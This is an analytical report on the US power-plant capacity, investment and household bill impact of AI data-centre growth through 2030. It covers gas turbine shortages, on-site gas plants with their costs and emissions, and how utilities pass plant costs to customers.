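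US gas turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Buyers ordered another 18 GW in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, they would order 72 GW for the full year, passing the record of 66 GW set in 2000. Levitt and Giuffre counted 14 GW of orders for large turbines in 2024, which was a 20-year high.

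GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's backlog was nearly 70 GW in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It had booked 15 GW in one quarter, and customers had to wait three years or more.

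Together the two backlogs are about six times the gas capacity in Moody's estimate, but the companies sell worldwide. Spencer and Singh write that global turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. US developers are bidding against buyers in other countries that also need more electricity.

Based on its figures, Siemens Energy appears to be receiving orders much faster than it can fill them. If the company needs at least three years to work through 70 GW, it delivers no more than about 23 GW a year, while orders of 15 GW a quarter come to 60 GW a year. Waiting times will keep growing until the company's new production lines open or its customers order less.

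Manufacturers have a good reason to expand carefully. After the boom of 2000, US orders collapsed and stayed between zero and 11 GW a year through 2023. A company with enough factories to make 66 GW a year would have left most of them idle for two decades. The new boom depends heavily on data centres, whose demand after 2030 nobody can forecast well. GE Vernova's orders may already have eased a little, judging by Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

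The shortage of turbines also lets manufacturers charge more, and data-centre developers can afford the higher prices. Another US$1,000 per kilowatt for the power plant adds only 2–3% to the cost of an AI data centre, including its computers, and a developer would probably rather pay that than leave the computers without power for a year. A utility that needs a turbine to supply ordinary customers has to pay the same price.

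Batteries are the obvious substitute for plants that would run only at peak times. Wood Mackenzie's *Four-hour battery storage now beats gas peaking on cost globally* (2026) found that four-hour storage was cheaper than simple-cycle gas in all 43 markets where the energy consultancy modelled both, partly because of turbine shortages. Lazard's US figures are less favourable to batteries. Without tax credits, they average US$251 per MWh for four-hour storage and US$210 for simple-cycle gas, though a 30% credit would close most or all of that gap.

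How much a battery replaces also depends on the grid's rules. PJM counts 55% of a four-hour battery's capacity towards meeting peak demand, compared with 63% for a simple-cycle plant and 78% for a combined-cycle plant. At the midpoint prices, a dependable kilowatt in PJM costs about US$2,300 from batteries and US$2,200 from simple-cycle gas. From a combined-cycle plant at the quoted US$2,500 per kilowatt, it costs about US$3,200. The Texas grid operator counts 93% of a battery's capacity, which makes a dependable kilowatt from batteries much cheaper there. Batteries could therefore replace some of the missing turbines at peak demand, but power plants would still have to generate the electricity to charge them.

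### When a turbine has to be on order

The latest date for ordering a turbine follows from a simple subtraction:

latest order date = opening date − time from delivery to opening − delivery time

Construction takes about two years, but builders don't need the turbine at the start. The table gives the latest order date for different waiting times, assuming the turbine arrives one year before the plant opens. US orders from January 2024 up to each date are in brackets.

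| Wait for delivery | To open by the start of 2030 | To open by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2025 (65 GW) | End of 2026 (at least 83 GW) |
| 4 years | End of 2024 (14 GW) | End of 2025 (65 GW) |
| 5 years | End of 2023 (none) | End of 2024 (14 GW) |

The column for the start of 2030 matches the demand forecast more closely, because the IEA expects data centres to use 426 TWh over the whole of that year, and a plant that opens in December would supply hardly any of it.

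US buyers had ordered more than twice the necessary 30 GW in time for the start of 2030 if the wait is three years, but less than half of it if the wait is four. The three-year figure is probably closer for these orders, because early buyers joined a shorter queue. But even with a three-year wait, a developer who hasn't ordered a turbine by the end of 2026 will miss the start of 2030, and one who reserves a 2031 delivery from GE Vernova will miss it by a year or more.

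A developer can get round the queue by buying a smaller turbine, which may arrive sooner, or by taking over the place of someone whose project has failed. Both options usually cost more per kilowatt.

The turbines on order also have to supply customers other than data centres. S&P Global's analysts expect the United States to add more than 400 GW of capacity from all sources through 2030, including roughly 80 GW of gas plants. The 45 GW in Moody's estimate is about a ninth of that total, but its 30 GW of gas is almost two-fifths of the gas plants, so data centres will compete with other customers most for gas.

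Levitt and Giuffre had earlier expected 55–65 GW of new gas plants on the grid between 2025 and 2030, about twice their forecast from before the data-centre boom. The newer figure may be higher partly because it includes on-site plants. Developers' schedules fall between this forecast and the newer one. An inventory by the Environmental Defense Fund and Atlas Public Policy lists 68 GW of fossil-fuel capacity scheduled for 2026–2030, up from 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Developers Expand Fossil Power Plans Despite Wind, Solar Cost Edge* (2026).

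Moody's gas plants would take up 44% of that schedule. This is plausible, since the IEA expects data centres to account for around half of the growth in US electricity use. But much of the capacity will arrive late in the period. Levitt and Giuffre report that most new gas plants in PJM's fast-track programme won't be running before 2029, and that Texas's efforts to speed up construction will have little effect until then. A delay of 12 to 24 months would push many of these plants past 2030.

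### Permits, grid connections and workers

A developer with a turbine still needs an air permit, a gas supply, a grid connection and a construction crew. Lazard attributes higher costs and long development times partly to permitting delays and limited pipeline capacity. E3 describes growing competition for the workers who build and run gas plants. These problems reinforce each other, because if a permit is delayed six months, the construction crew may have moved to another project.

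Grid equipment is scarce too. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030. The added capacity will mostly help projects after the period Moody's estimate covers. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids, rather than AI chips, as the industry's real bottleneck.

If a data centre can't connect to the grid until 2032, its share of the new power plants isn't needed until then either. It is costly to finish either the data centre or the plants before the other is ready.

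### How many planned plants developers drop

In 2025, developers withdrew more than 750 GW of planned plants from US grid connection queues and added 600 GW of new requests, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data cited by Rives and Dlin. The withdrawals were about 17 times the capacity in Moody's estimate.

The queue is a poor guide to serious projects because developers join early to find out what a connection would cost, and many leave once they know. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) looks instead at the projects that developers report to the EIA, which tend to be further along. Developers had 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants planned at the start of 2025 and cancelled 1.5 GW, or 2.9%, during the year. They cancelled 13.1 GW of the 281.7 GW of planned clean power projects, or 4.7%.

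If developers dropped 2.9% of fossil-fuel projects every year for four years, 89% would remain, or about 60 GW of the 68 GW scheduled by 2030. But one good year is a weak basis for such a forecast, because developers rarely cancel gas plants during a boom.

The completion rate over a longer period is much lower, at 32% for gas projects proposed between 2000 and 2018. Rives and Dlin count 222 gas plants in planning or early construction, with a combined capacity of about 154 GW. At that rate, about 49 GW would be built. This is still well above 30 GW, but it includes plants due after 2030 and plants for other customers.

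State restrictions on data centres could also cause cancellations. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. By then legislators in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay them, although six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. In August the governor of Texas ordered an audit of data-centre projects before they connect to the state's grid. A utility that loses its largest customer to such a rule can sell the electricity to others only if they need it, and perhaps at a lower price.

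Late plants are a bigger risk to Moody's estimate than cancelled ones. A plant delayed from 2030 to 2032 isn't counted as cancelled, but the money falls outside the period the estimate covers, and the data centre needs another source of power in the meantime. About 30 GW of new gas capacity for data centres looks achievable by the end of 2030 if turbines are delivered on schedule, but it looks unlikely that all of it will be in service for the whole of that year.

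### How demand and gas prices change the total

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The demand rows use Moody's ratios, in which 210 TWh of demand growth requires 45 GW of new plants costing US$110 billion.

| Assumption | New plants | Building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's estimate, with growth of about 210 TWh | 45 GW | US$110 billion |
| Growth of 152 TWh (the IEA's Headwinds Case, scaled to the US) | 33 GW | US$80 billion |
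| Growth of 300 TWh (Rabobank) | 64 GW | US$157 billion |
| Growth of 362 TWh (S&P's 451 Research) | 78 GW | US$190 billion |
| Gas plants cost US$500 less per kilowatt | 45 GW | US$95 billion |
| Gas plants cost US$500 more per kilowatt | 45 GW | US$125 billion |
| Gas plants cost US$2,400–2,600 per kilowatt (Lazard's quotes) | 45 GW | US$95–101 billion |
| Data centres cut a third of their use at the tightest hours, saving 12 GW of gas plants | 33 GW | US$75 billion |
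| Growth of 300 TWh, and gas plants cost US$500 more per kilowatt | 64 GW | US$179 billion |

The total depends more on the demand forecast than on the price of the plants. Choosing a different forecast from the table changes the total by up to US$80 billion, while a change of US$500 per kilowatt in the price of gas plants, which is large by historical standards, changes it by US$15 billion.

Electricity demand and plant prices would probably move together. If data centres needed an extra 300 TWh of electricity instead of 210, developers would order more turbines from the same few factories, and prices would rise. Weak demand would lower both the number of plants and the price of each. The likely range of costs is therefore wider than the single changes suggest, so the last row combines two of them.

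The higher rows also depend on manufacturers being able to supply the turbines. With Moody's mix of plants, 78 GW would include about 52 GW of gas, almost two-thirds of all the gas capacity that S&P Global expects the country to add through 2030. Instead of building that much gas, developers would more likely turn to solar, batteries and smaller generators, keep old plants open or build fewer data centres. US$190 billion is a fair estimate of the investment 362 TWh would require, but the industry might not be able to spend that much by 2030.

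### Other investment totals

Wood Mackenzie expects annual US spending on power-generation equipment for data centres to rise from US$2.6 billion in 2025 to as much as US$65 billion by 2030 (Wade, 2026, *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*). The US$65 billion appears to cover a single year, so it is probably not directly comparable with Moody's US$110 billion. If spending grew at a steady rate to that level, it would total about US$130 billion from 2026 to 2030.

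The two totals would then be fairly close, though Wood Mackenzie's covers equipment, while Moody's covers whole power plants, including construction. Wood Mackenzie's figure may also include equipment for plants that won't open until after 2030. Wood Mackenzie expects US customers to spend up to US$215 billion in total on power-plant equipment, so data centres would account for 30% of the market, up from less than 2% in 2020.

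The IEA's figure of US$3.9 trillion for data-centre investment from 2026 to 2030 is worldwide and is mostly for buildings and computers. Morales puts the figure in the agency's newer report at US$4 trillion. If energy made up a fifth of the US$3.9 trillion, it would come to US$780 billion, about seven times Moody's estimate. The US accounts for 45% of worldwide data-centre electricity use, and the same share of US$780 billion would be about US$350 billion. That amount would have to include much more than new power plants, such as grid connections, transformers and the electrical equipment inside data centres.

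Moody's estimate for Malaysia, about US$20–23 billion for 14–17 GW over ten years, is the most comparable, since it also covers new generating capacity. At the Malaysian cost per kilowatt, the 45 GW for US data centres would cost about US$62 billion. Data centre demand in Malaysia starts from a much lower base. Xinhua reports a government projection that data centres will use 31% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2035, up from 4% in 2025. Malaysian utilities also have five more years than American ones, so they can order some of their turbines after the worst of the shortage has passed.

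## Power plants built on data-centre sites

Moody's expects plants on data-centre sites to provide about 30% of the new capacity, or roughly 13.5 GW. Developers have announced about ten times that much, though by late 2026 only a few gigawatts were running. On-site power usually costs more than grid power and needs more spare capacity, but it may let a data centre open years earlier.

### Why developers don't wait for the grid

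Builders can finish a data centre in 12 to 24 months, but a grid connection takes 36 to 84, according to *The sprint* (2026) by RaboResearch, Rabobank's research arm. AEP Ohio, which serves much of central Ohio, told PJM in late 2025 that it couldn't reliably serve any of 13 GW of new data-centre load until the last quarter of 2031. A developer who broke ground there in early 2026 could finish the building in two years, then wait almost four more years for grid power.

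Waiting is expensive because computers lose value quickly. At US$40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW AI data centre costs US$40–50 billion. If its owner writes it off over five years, each idle year costs US$8–10 billion. (A developer who knows the connection date can buy the computers later and lose only the profit.) By contrast, RaboResearch estimates that electricity makes up 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data centre, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 10–15%.

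On-site plants also avoid some of the approvals that slow grid projects. Volcovici (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Gas plants for US data centers to be major source*, that some plants have moved ahead within weeks or months, without the years of permitting, environmental studies and public hearings that plants of this size typically go through. Developers argue that many of the rules don't apply to a plant that serves only private customers.

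### How a self-powered site works

1. A pipeline brings gas to the site, where engines, turbines or fuel cells turn it into electricity. Most sites use many small units instead of a few large ones.
2. Spare units run at low output or stand by, ready to take over when others break down or need maintenance.
3. Batteries absorb changes in the computers' power use that are too fast for the generators.
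4. Diesel generators, or turbines that can burn stored liquid fuel, cover an interruption in the gas supply. Spare gas turbines don't help if they all depend on the same pipeline.
5. When a grid connection arrives, the owner can switch to grid power and keep the plant as backup, run both together, or move the generators elsewhere.

Developers choose generators mostly by how soon they can get them. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take about 90 days to install, according to Oracle, but cost US$3,000–4,000 per kilowatt. Reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a lorry's engine, produce 2.5–35 MW each, cost US$1,700–2,000 per kilowatt and take one to two years. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from aircraft engines, take about as long and produce 25–50 MW each. The large turbines in the most efficient plants take longer than many grid connections.

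The batteries have to react fast. According to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025), demand from AI training can swing between nearly idle and full load in fractions of a second. Spencer and Singh cite one group of training computers whose power use jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative turbine can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50 MW turbine would need almost a minute to catch up. A battery could cover the gap with less than 200 kilowatt-hours, but it would have to deliver 24 MW almost instantly. Operators can also smooth the load by giving the chips pointless calculations to do, but this wastes electricity.

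### Spare capacity for a 1 GW data centre

Spencer and Singh find that a data centre generating its own power needs 30–70% extra capacity, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3–1.7 GW of generators. Data centres typically aim to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance.

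A simple probability calculation gives a similar range. Suppose the site uses 50 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. It needs 20 of them to produce 1 GW. If the owner builds 26, the site falls short only when seven or more are out at once. The chance of that at any given moment is:

P(shortfall) = sum over all k > S of C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

N is the number of turbines (26), S is the number of spares (6), q is the chance that any one turbine is out (5%), and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from N. The chance that more than six turbines are out at once is 0.022%, or about two hours a year. With 25 turbines, the shortfall would last almost 11 hours a year. Batteries and diesel generators would have to cover those hours.

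The table shows the smallest plant that would keep the shortfall to about two hours a year. The costs use Spencer and Singh's assumed prices per kilowatt for turbines and RaboResearch's price for engines.

| Size of each unit | Plant needed at 95% availability | Plant needed at 85% availability | Building cost at 95% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW (engine) | 1.1 GW | 1.26 GW | US$1.9–2.2 billion |
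| 50 MW (turbine) | 1.3 GW | 1.65 GW | US$3.3 billion |
| 100 MW (turbine) | 1.5 GW | 1.9 GW | US$3.0 billion |
| 200 MW (turbine) | 1.8 GW | 2.4 GW | US$3.0 billion |

Larger turbines are cheaper per kilowatt, but they need so much more spare capacity that most of the saving disappears. Engines need the least spare capacity because a site has several hundred of them, so losing one barely reduces its output. The energy-data company Enverus likewise estimates that engines and fuel cells can need as little as 10% extra capacity, compared with roughly 50% for large turbines (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

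The calculation assumes that the data centre always draws its full 1 GW and that turbines fail independently. Real sites usually draw less, and their owners can schedule maintenance for quiet periods, so they may need fewer spares. But a design fault shared by every turbine, or a frozen pipeline, would make the true risk much higher.

On-site plants also raise the total capacity the country needs, because they require more spare capacity than the grid does. If 9 GW of data centres relied on on-site plants with 50% extra capacity, they would need 13.5 GW, which is Moody's figure. If they drew from the grid, with a 15% reserve, they would need a little over 10 GW. The difference of about 3 GW would cost roughly US$9 billion at the gas-plant price implied by Moody's estimate.

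### What on-site power costs

S&P Global put the cost of on-site power at US$160–170 per MWh in June 2026, including spare units and the equipment that runs a site as its own small grid. That was at least twice the typical grid tariff for large customers. Higher equipment and labour costs had raised the cost of on-site power by 30–50% in two years.

Other estimates show a smaller gap. RaboResearch puts on-site gas power at US$100–165 per MWh and grid alternatives at US$90–95. Spencer and Singh find that even with very reliable turbines, on-site power costs more than typical industrial grid prices in much of the United States. If the turbines are available only 85% of the time, they find it costs US$180–220 per MWh.

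Much of the range comes from how many years the owner has to recover the building cost. The next table is based on a US$3 billion, 1.5 GW plant that supplies a 1 GW data centre averaging 75% of its maximum use. The interest rate is 7%, gas costs US$3.50 per million Btu and the heat rate is 8.5 million Btu per MWh. The table excludes batteries, pipelines and the resale value of the turbines.

| Years in use | Building cost per MWh | Fuel and upkeep per MWh | Total per MWh |
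|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | US$111 | US$35 | US$146 |
| 10 | US$65 | US$35 | US$100 |
| 20 | US$43 | US$35 | US$78 |

Power from a plant used only as a five-year bridge to the grid is therefore very expensive, while power from one that runs for 20 years costs about the same as S&P's grid price. An owner who can resell the turbines after five years would have a lower net cost than the first row shows, as long as turbines are still scarce.

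An AI company could afford even S&P's gap. A 1 GW data centre at 75% average use consumes 6.57 TWh a year, so paying an extra US$80 per MWh would cost about US$525 million a year. If the computers would otherwise sit idle, opening one year earlier would pay for at least 15 years of that extra cost.

Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site power is necessarily faster for large numbers of data centres, because developers must wait for turbines, permits are complex and some regions are short of pipeline capacity.

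### Plans, construction sites and working plants

Announced capacity has grown quickly. Cleanview, a research firm that tracks US power and data-centre projects, found 46 self-powered data centres with a combined 56 GW in its first count, *Bypassing the Grid*. By August 2026 it had found around 60, with 97 GW of on-site plants planned into the early 2030s, according to *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, a story by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News. Only about 2 GW was online.

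BloombergNEF's totals are larger. In March it counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas plants worldwide, with 2 GW operating and around 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) put the November count at 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States. The total grew by almost 60% in eight months, but it counts proposals, and BloombergNEF doesn't treat it as a forecast.

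Trackers can easily count a project twice because developers often hide who their customers are. In August, Cleanview linked Amazon to a 7.5 GW plant in Texas by comparing building permits, air permits and satellite images, and Amazon confirmed the link. The plant had received its air permits in January, the same month Texas approved up to 7.7 GW of gas turbines for Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch, which the American Action Forum describes as the largest approved gas power project in the country. The two are probably the same project, in which case a list that included both would overstate capacity by about 7.5 GW.

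Satellite images provide a better test of what is real. Spencer and Singh tracked 63 on-site plants with a combined 50 GW.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No construction yet | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | 5% |

About one-fifth of the capacity was therefore at an early or middle stage of construction. Together with the finished plants, this makes about 13 GW, close to Moody's 13.5 GW. Some of these projects may stall, but they have almost five years to finish, and more projects are following. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reported in October that Cleanview's count of operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

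### Moody's 30% beside other forecasts

The forecasts are easy to misread because some are for power-plant capacity and others are for the data-centre demand that the plants serve. Enverus expects 25.5 GW of demand from all new self-powered industrial sites, and 31.6 GW of plants to supply it. Data centres account for 22.5 GW, or 88%, of the demand, so their share of the plants would be about 28 GW.

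RaboResearch reports that S&P expects 22–32 GW of on-site plants by 2030, after checking which projects have permits, firm equipment orders and fuel contracts. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, has the highest forecast. It expects more than 40 GW by 2028, and it expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from then on.

| Forecast | Demand served on site | Plants | Share of US data-centre growth |
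|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, through 2030 | About 8–10 GW | 13.5 GW | About 25–32% |
| IEA, in Spencer and Singh, worldwide by 2030 | 9–20 GW | 15–27 GW | 6–13% |
| S&P, in RaboResearch, by 2030 | – | 22–32 GW | About a quarter |
| Enverus, in Haubert, 2026–2030 | 22.5 GW | About 28 GW | 36% |
| SemiAnalysis | – | More than 40 GW by 2028 | Well over half from 2028 |

The demand and share in Moody's row are estimates based on the plants having 30–70% extra capacity and data centres adding 32 GW at their busiest, as in the worked example for the whole country.

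Moody's forecast of 13.5 GW of on-site plants is lower than most of these forecasts, although its 30% share for on-site plants is not low. If Enverus's 36% share applied to 32 GW of growth, on-site plants would serve 11.5 GW of demand, which would take about 14 GW of plants with Enverus's average of 24% extra capacity. Enverus forecasts twice as much on-site capacity mainly because it expects data centres to add about 62 GW of demand. If the IEA's demand forecast is too low, Moody's figure for on-site plants is probably too low.

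The IEA's forecast is hard to interpret. The agency expects most of the 15–27 GW of plants to be in the United States, but 6–13% of the 48 GW of US data-centre capacity it expects by 2030 is only 3–6 GW, which leaves most of the 9–20 GW of demand unexplained. The lower end of its range for plants, 15 GW worldwide, is close to Moody's estimate and the upper end is twice as high, but its percentages imply a much smaller role for on-site power.

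SemiAnalysis has some evidence for its high forecast. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders. A company that has paid for turbines is much more likely to build a plant than one that has only announced plans. But turbines can arrive before a site has gas, permits or a tenant, and some orders may be for plants that open after 2028.

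Tim Hade of Voltus, which pays electricity customers to adjust their use, thinks the timeline is a fantasy, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. He expects flexible demand to matter more over the next three to five years. Voltus would benefit from that, just as SemiAnalysis benefits from interest in the data it sells. About 2 GW was running in August 2026, so reaching 40 GW by 2028 would require extraordinarily fast construction. S&P's range seems more realistic.

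### From xAI's turbines in Memphis to Abilene

Elon Musk's AI company xAI drew wide attention to on-site power by bringing mobile gas turbines to its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, because the grid couldn't supply the site in time. The site eventually had up to 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of more than 400 MW. The company scaled them back when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries came online, as supporters of temporary plants would expect.

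But xAI was also expanding across the state line in Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP has sued the company, accusing it of unlawfully running turbines there to power its Memphis operations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026) reports that xAI's Memphis campus used some turbines without permits, and that the legal disputes were still going on in November. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP, fears that a defeat would encourage data centres across the country to do the same.

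The dispute is partly about local air pollution. Gas turbines and engines emit fine particles, toxic substances such as formaldehyde and benzene, and nitrogen oxides, which aggravate lung disease. Before a large power plant opens, there are normally public hearings where neighbours can object to its location or ask for better pollution controls. If a company trucks in turbines and starts them before it has a permit, neighbours have to go to court instead.

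A photograph in AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) shows work continuing on a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, on 2 August 2026, and its caption names the builder as SpaceXAI. The company's other purchases look long-term. It has ordered large turbines from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility for the Colossus expansion. In May, Musk bought APR Energy, which runs more than a gigawatt of portable turbines, according to Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*.

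In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe chose a more conventional design for a site that serves Oracle and OpenAI. The design combines two models of mid-sized turbine: GE Vernova's LM2500XPRESS, adapted from an aircraft engine, and Caterpillar's Titan 350. Crusoe can add these turbines as the computers arrive, without waiting for one very large unit.

Other developers have chosen engines. A plant for the data-centre company Novva in West Jordan, Utah, recently started running on four blocks of gas engines. Thomas describes it as one of the largest on-site plants in operation. In West Virginia, the developer of a planned 2 GW campus with Microsoft as its main tenant has ordered more than 1 GW of Caterpillar engines. At 2.5 MW each, that would be over 400 engines to maintain.

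### Emissions and temporary plants that may stay

In November 2026 BloombergNEF estimated that the gas plants announced for US data-centre sites would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if developers built and ran them all. It also described the increase as equivalent to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions, but 345 million tonnes is 23% of the sector's 1,485 million tonnes. The 10% is probably a net figure, calculated by subtracting what grid plants would have emitted to supply the same data centres.

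Day and Chediak's earlier estimate, 318 million tonnes for 126 GW, was higher per gigawatt. They also calculated that emissions could reach a third of the power sector's total if the plants ran at full output all year. Plants with so much spare capacity are very unlikely to do that. For example, a 1.5 GW plant supplying a 1 GW data centre that uses 750 MW on average would have a capacity factor of only 50%.

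Most on-site plants emit much more greenhouse gas per unit of electricity than the grid. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, estimates that engines emit the equivalent of about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh and simple-cycle turbines about 705. These figures include methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines or escapes unburnt through the engines. Without methane, engines and turbines still emit 31–63% more than average grid power. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7–10% more than the US average, but developers have chosen them less often.

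It also makes sense to compare on-site plants with new gas plants, because utilities would build those to supply large data centres. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal provides nearly 60% of grid electricity, Hausfather finds that engines and simple-cycle turbines are about as dirty as the local grid but emit 55–64% more than a new combined-cycle plant would. He could identify the equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity, so the future mix may be cleaner or dirtier than the one he describes.

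Moody's 13.5 GW would produce 59 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 50%. If engines and simple-cycle turbines generated all of it, they would emit the equivalent of 42–44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about an eighth of BloombergNEF's total for all announced plants.

BloombergNEF is more worried about how long the plants will run. Many developers describe them as temporary, and S&P Global expects most sites to move to the grid eventually because grid power is cheaper and more reliable. But once an owner has paid for a plant, the building cost no longer affects whether to run it. Fuel and upkeep cost about US$35 per MWh in the example above, less than half of S&P's grid price. The owner therefore saves money by running the plant and keeping the grid connection as backup, unless the grid contract charges for unused electricity.

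A gas plant on the grid can run less when solar and wind power are plentiful. An isolated on-site plant can't do this unless the site has its own solar panels or wind turbines, so the gap between its emissions and the grid's will widen as the grid gets cleaner. With a grid connection, the same plant could stay off for most of the year and run only when the grid is short of power. It would then emit very little and could avoid the need to build another plant for peak demand.

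## What the plants add to electricity bills and who pays

Moody's estimates that the new plants could add US$25–30 billion a year to US electricity costs, and that data centres will pay as much as US$15 billion of it directly. If all other customers shared the rest evenly, a typical home would pay about US$27–41 more a year. Actual increases will vary much more, because states and grid operators divide these costs differently. In PJM's territory, data centres have already added more than US$6 billion a year to the cost of reserving power plants, mostly to serve data centres that had not yet been built.

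### From US$110 billion to a yearly cost

A regulated utility doesn't charge customers for a plant all at once. Each year it collects a revenue requirement, the total it needs to cover its expenses and earn a return on its investment:

revenue requirement = rate base × rate of return + depreciation + taxes + operating costs

The rate base is the value of the utility's assets that customers haven't yet paid off, and depreciation is the part they pay off each year. The table applies this formula to all 45 GW in their first full year, as if one utility owned them. The return is Lazard's 7.7% cost of capital, and the other assumptions are round numbers typical of the industry.

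| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return for lenders and shareholders | 7.7% of US$110 billion | US$8.5 billion |
| Depreciation | 30 equal yearly payments | US$3.7 billion |
| Income tax | Shareholders provide half the money and earn 10% after a 25% tax | US$1.8 billion |
| Property tax and insurance | 1% of the building cost | US$1.1 billion |
| Gas | 4 billion cubic feet a day at US$3.50 per million Btu | US$5.3 billion |
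| Staff, upkeep and nuclear fuel | US$45 per kilowatt | US$2.0 billion |
| Total | | US$22.4 billion |

The total is about 10% below the bottom of Moody's range. Paying off the plants over 20 years instead of 30 would raise it to US$24.2 billion. Plants also pay for pipeline transport, so their gas could cost slightly more. At US$5 per million Btu delivered, the total would be US$24.6 billion. Moody's range is therefore reasonable, but reaching it requires somewhat less favourable assumptions than those behind the original total.

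A utility's yearly charge for a plant is highest at the start. After 15 years, customers would have paid off half of the US$110 billion, and the return and income tax would have halved too. If the gas price stayed the same, the yearly total would then be about US$17 billion.

### Why data centres might pay half

The direct payment of up to US$15 billion a year covers plants on the data centres' sites, according to The Straits Times. That would be 50–60% of the yearly cost, although on-site plants make up only about 30% of the build.

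Part of the difference arises because nearly all on-site plants burn gas, and gas plants are the expensive ones in Moody's mix. At the implied US$2,910 per kilowatt, 13.5 GW would cost US$39 billion, or 36% of the total. These plants would also burn about 45% of the gas. Under the assumptions in the table, they would cost their owners US$8.4 billion a year, still far below US$15 billion.

The rest could come from faster repayment. A developer who needs a plant only until it gets a grid connection might recover the plant's cost over five years. That would raise the yearly cost of on-site plants to US$14.9 billion and the total for all plants to US$28.9 billion, both of which fit what Moody's reported. A short repayment period is the simplest explanation, though Moody's may have reached its figures another way.

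If it is the right one, the large direct payment does little for other customers, because the plants on the grid cost US$14 billion a year whether the on-site plants take five years to pay off or 30. That is close to the top of the US$10–15 billion left after subtracting the direct payments from Moody's total.

### What a household would pay

Moody's figures imply that customers other than data centres will use about 3,834 TWh in 2030. Spreading US$10–15 billion over that use would add 0.26–0.39 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay US$27–41 more, or roughly US$2–3 a month.

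This assumes that data centres pay nothing towards the plants on the grid, but they will pay something because they buy electricity from the grid like other customers. The next table shows how much the household's share depends on who pays.

| How the cost is divided | Added cost per home per year |
|---|---|
| Data centres pay for everything | Nothing |
| Data centres pay US$15 billion directly, and all grid customers, including data centres, share the rest | US$25–37 |
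| Data centres pay US$15 billion directly, and other customers pay the rest | US$27–41 |
| Data centres pay only 30% of the total | US$48–58 |
| Data centres pay nothing | US$68–82 |

Households would also pay indirectly when shops and factories passed on their own higher bills. The table also leaves out new transmission lines.

Bill increases would vary widely around the national average because data centres cluster in certain regions. PJM's territory has about 66 million residents, a fifth of the US population. If customers there paid half of the US$10–15 billion, and homes there used as much electricity as elsewhere, each home would pay about US$68–103 more a year. Homes in the rest of the country would pay US$17–26 more. The increases would also depend on spare capacity and state rules on what large customers must pay.

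### How plant costs reach customers

In many states, utilities own power plants and a state commission sets their rates. A utility asks the commission to add a new plant to the utility's rate base, the investment on which it may earn a return. If the commission agrees, it divides the total revenue the utility may collect among groups of customers such as households, shops and factories, usually according to how much electricity they use in total and at peak times.

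Charging every customer a rate based on average costs can shift the cost of new plants onto other customers, even when nobody intends it. If new plants cost more per unit of electricity than old ones, a data centre that caused the utility to build one pays less than the plant costs, and everyone else makes up the difference. A utility commission can prevent this by putting data centres in their own customer group and charging them for the new plants.

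Other states have opened generation to competition. Their utilities mostly run the wires and buy electricity from independent plants. In much of the country, a grid operator also runs a capacity market, an auction in which plants earn money for promising to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost to their customers.

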